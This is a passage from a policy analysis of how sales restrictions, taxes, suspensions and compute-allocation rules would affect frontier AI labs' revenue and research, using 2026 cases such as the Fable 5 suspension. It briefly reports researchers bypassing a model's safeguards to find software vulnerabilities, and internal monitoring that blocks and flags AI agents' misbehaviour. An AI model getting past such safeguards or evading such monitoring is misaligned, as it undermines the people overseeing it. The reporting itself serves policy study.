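A rule that requires 80 units of safety data changes nothing, because the firm already buys more. A rule that requires 200 raises the total cost to $250 and leaves only $50 to divide, so the provider's profit from this customer falls by half, although the firm keeps using the model. At 400 units, the cost exceeds the savings and the firm stops using AI. Estimates that count only the customers a rule drives away would leave out the profit lost on customers who stay.

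Tsoy also finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit. A mild rule may therefore have no effect on sales, because firms already do more than it requires. Strict rules, audits of the provider's model and larger fines all reduce profits and might slow adoption. The analysis models spending on safety but not on capability, so it cannot show whether a provider with lower profits would train a smaller model next time. It also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement.

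A pre-market approval requirement could cut sales much more than liability would if it applied to general-purpose models and not just to particular uses. Labs grow by releasing better models, and an approval process delays each release. Anthropic's sales rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If new models accounted for all of that growth, a three-month wait would leave sales 32% lower than without it; if they accounted for half, sales would be 16% lower. A lab's sales would run at most three months behind, and the percentage loss will shrink as growth slows. Even so, the loss is many times what any sector ban now in force could cause.

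### Limits on agents

Rules about agents could bind the labs' most important customers, but existing ones mostly govern other uses. For example, California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for software that makes significant decisions about people, in areas such as lending, hiring and health care, with little or no human involvement. From January 2027, businesses that use such software must tell the people affected and often let them opt out. A company can avoid these duties by having a competent person review each decision. The rules don't cover an agent that rewrites a company's billing software, because it makes no such decisions.

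Courts are deciding whether websites can block AI agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' password-protected accounts, but an appeals court then put the order on hold. If websites win the right to block agents, shopping and research agents will lose much of their value. Coding agents will lose less because they work mainly on the customer's own files.

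Restrictions on purchases by AI agents would cut the labs' sales even less for now, because the labs earn their money mainly from subscriptions and usage fees, whether or not an agent buys anything. European payment law already makes buyers confirm most online payments with two forms of identification, which an agent cannot easily supply alone.

A general rule against unattended action would cut sales far more. Suppose an engineer spends ten minutes setting up each task for a coding agent and checking the result, so she can get through 48 tasks in an eight-hour day. If the law makes her approve the agent's steps along the way, and this takes another ten minutes per task, she can manage only 24. Her employer's usage and bill would halve, even though the agent is as capable as before and she has not canceled anything.

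Anthropic's *Economic Index* found that 77% of use by customers' own software was automation, in which the customer hands over a whole task. If the same share applies to business revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI, automation accounts for 62% of Anthropic's sales, 80% of which come from business usage fees, and 38% of OpenAI's, half of which come from businesses. An approval rule that halved all of this use would then cut Anthropic's sales by 31% and OpenAI's by 19%.

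These figures are rough and probably too high. Some automated work, such as translating a batch of documents, involves no action that a person would need to approve. Customers would also adapt. An engineer who has to approve 200 steps a day will soon approve each one in seconds, without reading it. On the other hand, the 77% figure dates from 2025, before Cowork existed, and both companies have since pushed customers toward agents.

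### Taxes on output

A tax on each unit of AI output raises the price of AI and lets customers decide which uses to give up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a mild version in May 2025, in which the government would take perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it.

The effect on sales depends on how strongly customers react to prices. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, which is roughly the percentage fall in use when the price rises by 1%. If a lab adds a tax at rate $t$ to its price and $\varepsilon$ is constant, use falls to

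$$(1+t)^{-\varepsilon}$$

of its former level, and so does the lab's revenue after tax. A 20% tax would reduce sales by 9% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, by 17% if it is 1, and by 31% if it is 2. Amodei's 3% would reduce them by about 3% in the middle case.

Falling prices can soon outweigh a tax of this kind. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with the previous model. With a 20% tax added, the same task would still cost about 28% less than before. Sales would be lower than without the tax but could easily keep growing.

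A fixed charge per token would fall hardest on cheap models. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to the price of a model that sells for $10 per million and 100% to the price of one that sells for $1. This would make the most expensive models relatively more attractive, which is the opposite of what anyone trying to slow frontier development wants.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, Calero criticizes flat token taxes for a related reason: they burden weak models that help workers as well as strong models that replace them. He prefers a rate that rises with capability, though he admits that capability is hard to measure. In a footnote, he grants that a token tax would add friction to the loop from revenue to investment to research, but he considers this a poor way to control capability because the effect is so indirect.

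### Replacement customers and open-weight models

A lab short of computing power turns some demand away by limiting customers' usage or charging more. If a law removes some customers, the lab can sell their capacity to others. Suppose demand exceeds the lab's capacity by 20%. A ban that removes 1% of demand then does not reduce its sales, because demand still exceeds capacity. An approval rule that removes 31% leaves demand at 83% of capacity, so sales fall by 17%, not 31%.

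There are signs of such a shortage. Calero describes the industry as already constrained by compute, and Anthropic's prospectus lists changing usage limits among the risks for customers. New customers are unlikely to fully replace the lost sales, since the lab presumably served the customers who paid best first and must lower its price to win the rest. If Anthropic instead let its short-term chip rentals lapse when customers left, its sales would fall, but so would some of its highest costs. Once new data centers catch up with demand, the chips that served a lost customer will sit idle.

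Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, make the labs' losses larger because a company can switch to one and keep using AI without paying the lab. Suppose a company pays a lab $1 million a year. Running an open-weight model on its own machines would cost $600,000, and the weaker results would cost it another $500,000. The company stays with the lab if a tax on its payments is below 10%. At 11% it leaves, so the lab loses the whole $1 million and the government collects nothing.

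Calero concludes that open-weight models limit how high a deployment tax can go. A government that wants revenue or wants to protect jobs has good reason to keep the rate low enough that customers don't switch to those models. Someone who only wants to reduce the labs' income might welcome the switch, at least until the makers of open-weight models earned enough to compete at the frontier.

Switching models doesn't help a customer escape a law that binds the customer. A ban on AI therapy, for instance, applies to a clinic whichever model it uses. Duties that fall on a model's seller are easier to escape by switching. The EU's liability directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a product is still liable for the product.

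### Do labs need the regulated sectors?

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI since the early 2000s, debated the pace of AI progress with Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy gradually, with growing commercial value on the way to very powerful systems. Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep AI out of much of the economy, including housing and medicine, but that this would not stop developers from building powerful AI, because they did not need to sell to those sectors.

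Financial results from 2026 support Yudkowsky's view of which customers matter. Anthropic reached $17 billion of revenue in a quarter, mainly by selling to businesses, while Illinois and Nevada were barring AI from therapy. Its strongest product was coding. Hospitals and banks are surely among its customers, but much of what they buy is the same as what other customers buy, so a law against AI diagnosis does not stop a hospital's programmers from using Claude Code.

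Christiano was closer to the truth about whether labs need large markets. Customers now pay for nearly all of Anthropic's research, and investors fund OpenAI's in the hope that customers eventually will. Powerful AI has turned out to depend heavily on sales, but these are sales of AI for software development, an occupation that requires no license and that legislatures have hardly ever tried to regulate.

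## What happened when customers lost access to frontier models?

Governments cut customers off from frontier models in Italy in 2023 and twice in the United States in 2026, and Anthropic once chose to keep a model off general sale. The companies' sales kept growing each time. These cases are natural experiments, meaning events that can show cause and effect even though nobody arranged them for research. They are weak evidence about a lasting restriction, because most were short and all left customers with something else to buy.

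### Nineteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations to defend computer systems.

On the evening of Friday, June 12, the US government barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

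According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the order on June 30. Access to both models returned on July 1.

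Few people expected the suspension to last. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding on the day it began, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that he expected a settlement within 48 hours and another dispute six weeks later. By June 18, the odds on a prediction market that Fable 5 would return for American customers before July had risen from 49% to 69%, according to Octagon AI's *When will Anthropic restore Fable 5 access for US customers?*. Customers who believed those odds had little reason to switch suppliers.

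### What happened to Anthropic's sales

| | Before or during the suspension | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $11.6 billion (April to June) | $17.0 billion (July to September) |
| Annualized revenue | $47 billion (May) | $65 billion (July) |
| US businesses paying Anthropic | 42.4% (June) | 43.8% (August) |

The monthly figures come from the *Financial Times*, as relayed by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. The payment company Ramp estimates business adoption from its customers' bills.

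Nolan reports that growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Sales lost during the suspension can't explain the slowdown, because nearly all of them fell in the second quarter. The government lifted the order on the last day of that quarter, and Fable 5 returned the next day. If anything, the suspension made third-quarter growth look better than it was.

A rough estimate shows how little was at stake. Fable 5 made up 8% of Anthropic spending among Ramp's customers in July. Fortune (2026) put it at 11% two months after the release and reported that it had stalled there. Suppose Fable 5 would have earned the same share in June, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was perhaps $56 billion, about midway between the May and July figures. Over 19 days, the lost sales come to

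$$\$56\text{ billion} \times \frac{19}{365} \times (0.08 \text{ to } 0.11) \approx \$230 \text{ to } \$320 \text{ million}.$$

That is 2% to 3% of the quarter's revenue. Adding the higher figure back to the second quarter would reduce the third quarter's growth from 47% to 43%.

The true loss was probably smaller. Many customers must have paid to use Opus 4.8 instead. Subscribers were due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge for its first two weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). The model was expensive to run, so the suspension may have saved Anthropic money on those subscribers. By comparison, Nolan reports that price cuts and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

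A suspension could also do lasting damage by making customers wary. Axios suggested that businesses might spread their spending across several suppliers, which would limit growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Adoption figures give this some support. The share of American businesses using Anthropic rose from 34.4% in April, according to VentureBeat, to 42.4% in June. It then rose only 1.1 percentage points in July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, and about a third of a point in August.

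But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that overall business adoption of AI was slowing, and OpenAI underperformed in both months. If businesses had been leaving Anthropic because they feared another shutdown, OpenAI, its main rival, should have gained some of them. Rijo also reports a net revenue retention of about 900% in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

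The timing also suggests that something other than the suspension caused the slowdown. Annualized revenue rose 38% between May and July, the two months around the suspension. If the July figure is comparable with the company's accounts, average sales in August and September were only about 7% above July's, so the slowdown came mostly after Fable 5 had returned.

Mowshowitz blames a period of lower quality in Anthropic's models, stronger competition, and the rule that Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, and by late August its annualized revenue had grown 35% since the start of the quarter. Willison (2026) says in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that this competition forced Anthropic to drop its plan to charge all subscribers extra for Fable 5. With so many changes in a few weeks,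 nobody can isolate an effect as small as the suspension's.

### Investors and later models

Anthropic had raised $65 billion in late May, at a valuation of $965 billion, so it did not need new money in June. It had also filed confidentially for a share offering.

A contract that tracks the price of Anthropic's private shares fell 3.7% after the order, according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. The same percentage fall in the value of the whole company would be a loss of $36 billion, more than 100 times the estimate of lost sales. Investors may have been reacting to the chance of further orders. However, open positions in the contract totaled only $8.6 million. The price had also been near a record after Fable 5's launch, so some of the fall may have been due to fading excitement about the launch.

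While the ban was still in force, FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about companies and technology, estimated its effect on the share offering. Its median forecast for the date hardly changed, moving from December 20 to December 15, 2026, but the late end of its 80% range moved from May 2027 to April 2028. FutureSearch reasoned that regulators would take longer to review a prospectus that had to explain how the government could switch off the company's best product.

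In early November, Anthropic had not yet set a price or date for its IPO, but some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026).

Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, followed by Fable 5.1 and 5.2. These releases hardly test the funding argument, because a model released in July had almost certainly been in training before June 12, and Anthropic had enough cash to absorb a loss of a few hundred million dollars.

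The order could also have slowed research by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from its two newest models, since labs use their own models to write code and run experiments. A long ban on those terms might have hurt research more through lost internal use than through lost sales. An ordinary restriction on selling AI would not limit internal use.

The government's influence also spread to OpenAI, which the order did not cover. By June 27, the company had agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026).

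### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic was already in conflict with the government. It had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security.

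Anthropic challenged the designation in court. A federal district court in California largely sided with the company on August 27, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

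The direct loss was small because contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). At the third quarter's rate of sales, 1% would be $170 million a quarter.

The larger danger was that private companies would leave as well. Military contractors might have to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and others might avoid a supplier that the government had called a security risk. The early figures do not show companies leaving in large numbers. According to AI Directory, Ramp's lead economist said that Anthropic had its best month for business adoption in the month the Pentagon designated it a security risk. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's index for the first time. Its revenue more than doubled in the second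 quarter, and investors put in the $65 billion less than three months after the designation.

The publicity from the dispute may even have helped Anthropic. More likely, fast-growing demand for its coding tools hid whatever the company lost. Ramp's index counts the businesses that pay Anthropic, so it could also miss a few large contractors canceling while thousands of small firms signed up.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February order and the designation, as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also said that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts, and that the government might again take action like the June order. According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic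 also said in the filing that new rules on dealings with China could limit where it deploys its models and so narrow its market.

These warnings show that the company takes the risk seriously, but they are poor evidence of how large the risk is, because a company selling shares has good legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong. SpaceX gave investors a similar warning about losing the government's favor.

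### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company offered it only to selected organizations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software.

Most customers therefore had no access to Anthropic's strongest model for about two months, until Fable 5 came out. The company's revenue grew 144% in the same quarter, and customers kept buying the models they already used. Anthropic itself could also keep using Mythos Preview, and it says in its prospectus that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research.

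Fable 5's sales help explain why holding back the best model cost so little. It sells for $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Most customers preferred something cheaper even after the model became available, and in July Ramp's customers spent three and a half times as much on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. So a rule that kept only the most powerful models off the market might cost a lab around a tenth of its sales at first. The loss would grow as those models became cheaper and rivals caught up with the older ones still on sale.

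### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy imposed the first national ban on a leading chatbot in 2023, when the business was tiny compared with today. On March 31, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying that the company had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and refunded Italian subscribers. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check, and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

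David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected users in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass internet blocks rose at the same time, so some users probably regained access to ChatGPT during the ban.

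OpenAI must have lost very little revenue. If Italy supplied 2% of its sales (a guess), the four-week ban would have cost it about 0.15% of a year's revenue. GPT-4 had come out two weeks before the ban, and worldwide demand was growing quickly.

### If the restriction covered every lab and lasted for years

In each of these cases, customers could buy an older model, go to a rival or wait. For example, a customer who spends $100 a month on a model that the government suspends might move $60 to the same lab's older models and $30 to a rival, and postpone spending the other $10 until the model returns. The first lab would lose $40 that month and get $10 of it back later, and the industry as a whole would lose nothing.

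If the law instead covers the newest models of every lab and has no end date, the industry may lose the $30 and the $10, unless she spends that money on older models too. If it also covers older models, the labs lose the whole $100. A single-company suspension can't show how large that loss would be, because customers still have other options.

In its June statement, Anthropic argued that recalling models over such a narrow flaw would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier labs if the government applied the same standard to every lab. Existing models would stay on sale during such a halt, so revenue would fall slowly at first. But investors who are paying for future growth would have to reconsider their investment at once.

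An industry-wide rule could hurt a single lab less than a suspension of its own products. In June, Anthropic had to worry that its customers would switch to OpenAI and stay there. When a rule restricts every lab equally, no lab falls behind the others, and each has less reason to keep spending on research to keep up. This would increase a restriction's effect on research budgets, but studying one company at a time misses it.

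The interruptions also show how hard it is to keep a popular model off the market. Italy's ban and the June order each affected many customers, and each ended within a month, once the company made fairly modest changes. The Pentagon's designation has lasted much longer, but it directly threatens less than 1% of Anthropic's sales. A restriction meant to reduce research budgets would have to be broad and lasting, and no government has yet kept one in place for a frontier model on general sale.

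## Would labs move the freed computing power into research?

Labs would probably move the freed computing power into research wherever they have paid for the chips in advance. Most chips that serve customers can also run experiments, so a restriction on sales can increase R&D compute immediately, while the lost revenue reduces it only later. The increase from a moderate restriction would be small. If Anthropic or OpenAI lost a fifth of its sales, the freed chips would add about as much R&D compute as two to eight weeks of ordinary growth.

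### How labs divide their chips

Labs already use most of their compute for R&D. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference for customers. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft that year were divided between the two in nearly the same proportions. In the first half of 2026, inference for customers made up an even smaller share of Anthropic's compute spending.

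| Billions of dollars | R&D and other internal use | Customers | Internal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 60% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | 10.6 | 6.0 | 64% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 6.5 | at most 2.4 | at least 73% |

The split at the conglomerates is much less clear. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had computing power equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Google could move several hundred thousand chips into research without pushing DeepMind outside that range.

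### When the lost money outweighs the freed chips

In an example with invented numbers, a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for customers and 40 for R&D. A ban removes 20 units of customer demand. The lab has already paid for the chips, so it can immediately raise R&D from 40 units to 60.

Without the ban, the lab would have had 200 units next year, 80 of them for R&D. With the ban it earns less and buys fewer chips. Suppose it keeps the new 60% share for R&D and has a total of $T$ units. The ban then lowers next year's R&D compute only if

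$$0.6\,T < 80, \quad \text{or} \quad T < 133.$$

So the ban reduces research only if it eliminates more than two thirds of the lab's planned growth. Over the two years combined, the lab would have used 120 units for R&D without the ban and uses $60 + 0.6\,T$ with it. This two-year total is lower under the ban only if $T$ is below 100, meaning that the lab shrinks.

A lab short of money might not keep 60% of its chips in research. Without the ban, customer demand would have doubled to 120 units next year. If the ban still removes a third of that, 80 units of legal demand remain. A lab with 133 units that gives 80 (60%) to R&D has only 53 left for customers, so it turns away a third of the legal demand. If it serves all its customers first, R&D gets fewer than 80 units whenever the lab's total is below 160.

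| Next year's total | R&D at a 60% share | R&D if customers come first |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 120 |
| 160 | 96 | 80 |
| 133 | 80 | 53 |
| 100 | 60 | 20 |

Real labs have less to gain than this one, because they start with more of their chips in research. Let $r$ be the share of compute in R&D before the ban and $x$ the fraction of customer demand that the ban removes. If the lab moves all the freed chips and keeps the new split, R&D compute falls only if the total drops below plan by more than

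$$\frac{x(1-r)}{r + x(1-r)}.$$

At the invented lab, the ban reduces R&D compute once total compute falls 33% below plan. That threshold drops to 18% if R&D uses 60% of compute, as at Anthropic in 2025, and to 11% if R&D uses 73%.

The labs would also lose revenue as they gained research compute. By the earlier estimates, a 20% loss of sales would free computing power worth about $1.1 billion a quarter at OpenAI and $0.5 billion at Anthropic. OpenAI would lose less than $2 of revenue for each dollar's worth of research compute it gained, and Anthropic would lose almost $7.

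OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If it spreads that spending evenly over the year, the freed chips would raise its research compute by roughly 17%. At Anthropic, they would raise it by about 7%. Both increases are small compared with the labs' normal growth. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling annually while Anthropic's has quadrupled. At those rates, OpenAI would add 17% in about seven weeks anyway, and Anthropic would add 7% in about two and a half weeks.

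Even a ban on all sales would free chips equal to less than seven months of growth at OpenAI and less than three months at Anthropic. After that, the labs' research would depend on how fast they could keep buying chips. Their commitments to pay for compute would sustain those purchases for a while. Anthropic's committed payments for the year from October 2026 are about 1.8 times its annualized compute bill for the third quarter.

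### What gets in the way of switching

Other customers may take the freed chips before researchers do. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the biggest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still not have enough compute to meet full demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes research by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that found demand for tokens growing much faster than supply. While that shortage lasts, a mild restriction frees few chips and hardly speeds up or slows down research.

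Some serving chips are also outside the lab's control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run copies of the labs' models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the lab may be unable to reassign that capacity to research. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from such sales and did not pay for the compute, so a ban on them would have given it no chips. Anthropic does pay for this capacity but may be unable to reassign it, so the estimate that it could free $0.5 billion worth of chips a quarter is probably too high.

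Wiring may also make data centers built for serving finished models poor places for a lab's biggest training runs. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one calculation and exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections. A copy of a finished model runs on a much smaller group of chips, which can be almost anywhere.

This limits the lab only partly, because the final training run uses a small part of R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that share at 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese labs Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest goes to smaller experiments. Generating training data and having a model attempt practice problems are both inference, so serving chips suit them. A lab could move that work onto the freed chips, leaving its best-connected chips available for training.

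A lab might also prefer to give up the chips. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a contract that runs until May 2029 and that either company can cancel. Keeping that capacity for research would cost Anthropic $15 billion a year, with no customers to help pay for it.

Better models are also worth less to a lab that isn't allowed to sell them. Managers who expect a ban to last therefore have a commercial reason to cut research along with sales. But on Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop," meaning AI that improves itself, and it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. Managers who believe that will cut a lot of other things before research, and they will certainly use any chips they have to pay for anyway.

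### Making labs serve customers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed nearly the opposite of a sales restriction. Its *How to pace the US frontier* would make each lab spend a minimum share of its compute, for example 70%, on inference for outside customers. Another 25% would go to safety research that the lab conducts in the open or to outside safety nonprofits, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The lab would keep its revenue, but the rule would limit how it uses the chips that revenue buys.

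A customer minimum is easy to cheat without further rules. A lab could sell model access to a friendly company, have that company generate training data, buy the data back, and count the work as customer use. The AI Futures Project would bar labs from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on customers' data or logs of customer use. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that inference for customers was genuine. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be sufficient.

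The safety share raises a different problem. Safety and capability research overlap, so labs could use the share for capability research. To discourage this, the proposal would require labs to publish what they do with it. A lab that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay for the work alone and share the results with every competitor. The group suggests starting at about 5% of compute, which is low enough to do little harm even if labs misuse all of it. It would also let labs withhold things like code that would reveal a model's design.

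The group estimated the effect by running the two minimums through its forecasting model, starting when AI has fully automated software engineering. It assumed that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, so labs would in effect have 10% for capability research. The slowdown is substantial, but most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when AI is more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

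Growth would also erode the effect of a fixed percentage. Cutting capability research from 60% of a lab's compute to 10% is a sixfold reduction. If the lab's total compute keeps quadrupling each year, that 10% will match the original amount of capability compute after about 15 months, though it will still be a sixth of what the lab could have used without the rule. The group wants the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the minimums.

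Several of the proposal's other weaknesses concern enforcement:

- Labs could generate large amounts of training data before the rule takes effect and use it later.
- Engineers would go on making inference more efficient, so each chip left for research would do more.
- Labs could label research as inference. Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, suggests subtracting inference from a company's total compute to check its R&D figure, but concedes that mislabeling would defeat the check.
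- Auditors have no right of entry. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post observed that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, has employee-level access at Anthropic only because the company allows it, and that a company could narrow such access as soon as an audit threatened its training.

Ending the rule would be dangerous as well, because labs could move chips back into research as easily as they had moved them out. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to the same group's plan for an international agreement. It argues that compute and unused techniques pile up during the restriction, and that anyone who breaks the agreement can put them to use very quickly. A customer minimum builds up this overhang faster than a sales ban does, because labs keep the money to buy more chips.

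A government could combine the ban with a rule that at least 70% of the compute a lab runs must serve customers. The invented lab, with 40 units of legal demand left after the ban, could then run only 57 units in all. At most 17 would go to R&D, compared with 60 under the ban alone and 40 before it. The lab would have to leave 43 units idle or cut its prices until legal customers used more. It would probably cut prices, which would make the permitted kinds of AI cheaper and more common. That might disappoint people who supported the ban because they wanted less AI in daily life.

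IFP, a Washington think tank, has suggested a conditional version. Officials would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to shift computing power and staff to other work, such as inference and new applications.

### Models that only the lab can use

A law against selling a model does not stop its developer from using it. In *America First*, mtslive argues more generally that slowing the release of new capabilities need not slow internal progress much. Internal deployment has become valuable to labs in itself because the models do part of the research.

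In September 2026 Anthropic rated how much of its own AI research Claude performs, using a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to work that AI completes alone. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning that it completes most of a task from general instructions while people supervise, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that the share was below 1% in February, and that by August no measured task had reached full autonomy. Anthropic used Claude to rate about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution.

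A sales ban would free more chips for AI systems that do research. AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If Anthropic lost a fifth of its sales and gave all the freed chips to this work, the compute available for it would grow by more than half.

How much that would speed up progress is much less certain. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale at the time. The median answer was four times as much, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Anthropic believes the true figure is somewhat lower, because programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Even a researcher who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

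Outsiders see little of this. METR, a nonprofit, had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that confidential information wouldn't help other developers. A legislature that restricted sales could see products leave the market without knowing whether research had slowed.

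Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and track these figures. If every lab published them regularly, they would show whether chips had moved from serving customers to research after a restriction. Anthropic's published snapshot covers a single week, so it can't show a change over time.

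### What a lab loses along with its customers

Customers give a lab useful data as well as money. Their requests show which tasks people want done and where the model fails, and with permission the lab can train on some of their conversations. The AI Futures Project's rule against training on customer data suggests that it considers the data valuable.

A law that only reduced usage would have little effect on what a lab learns from its users. If ChatGPT lost a fifth of its conversations, OpenAI would still have far more than its staff could study. A lab would lose more if the law banned a whole type of use. If it couldn't sell agents, for example, it wouldn't see how they performed when customers used them to book travel or repair billing software, and more chatbot conversations would not make up for that.

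Internal deployment can replace some of what customers provide. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions that AI agents made on its own systems in August 2026. Its monitoring blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and people check around 50 of them. This gives the company plenty of evidence about how its agents misbehave, but the evidence comes from a workplace full of AI specialists, where agents mostly do the work an AI company needs.

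People outside a lab find other problems, as Amazon's researchers did when they found a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. If Anthropic had used that model only internally, the flaw might have gone unnoticed until a more capable model had it too. Losing this feedback can make a lab's research less safe without slowing it.

The rest of society learns from public use as well. Calero opposes limits on data centers partly because they would slow the spread of weaker AI, and that spread lets institutions find out what they cannot cope with. A school that has dealt with chatbots for three years is better prepared for agents than one that has never seen either. Under a long sales ban, labs could develop several generations of models internally, and the public would then get the latest one without having used those in between.

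The AI Futures Project offers an alternative that would reverse this order. Labs could sell a model as soon as they finished training it, but could not use it for AI research until nine months later. Customers would usually get each model before the lab's own researchers did. The group forecasts that progress under this rule would be faster than under the compute minimums while AI is weak, and slower once it is strong.

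## Would private investors make up the loss?

Private investors could easily cover what a well-funded frontier lab would lose from a moderate restriction. In November 2026 they put $117.6 billion into Anthropic, about ten times the cash it would lose in a year if its sales fell by a fifth. Investors would be far less willing to make up the loss if a rule permanently limited the whole industry's profits. OpenAI would then run short of money long before Alphabet or Meta, so the rule might leave fewer companies at the frontier without slowing its advance.

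### From future profits to present budgets

An investor who buys new shares in a lab gives it money to spend now in exchange for part of its later profits. A dollar of later profit is worth less than a dollar today, because the investor has to wait for it and it may never come. Let $E(\Pi_t)$ be the profit investors expect in year $t$, averaged over everything that might happen, and let $r$ be the yearly return they demand for waiting and taking risks. All the future profits together are then worth

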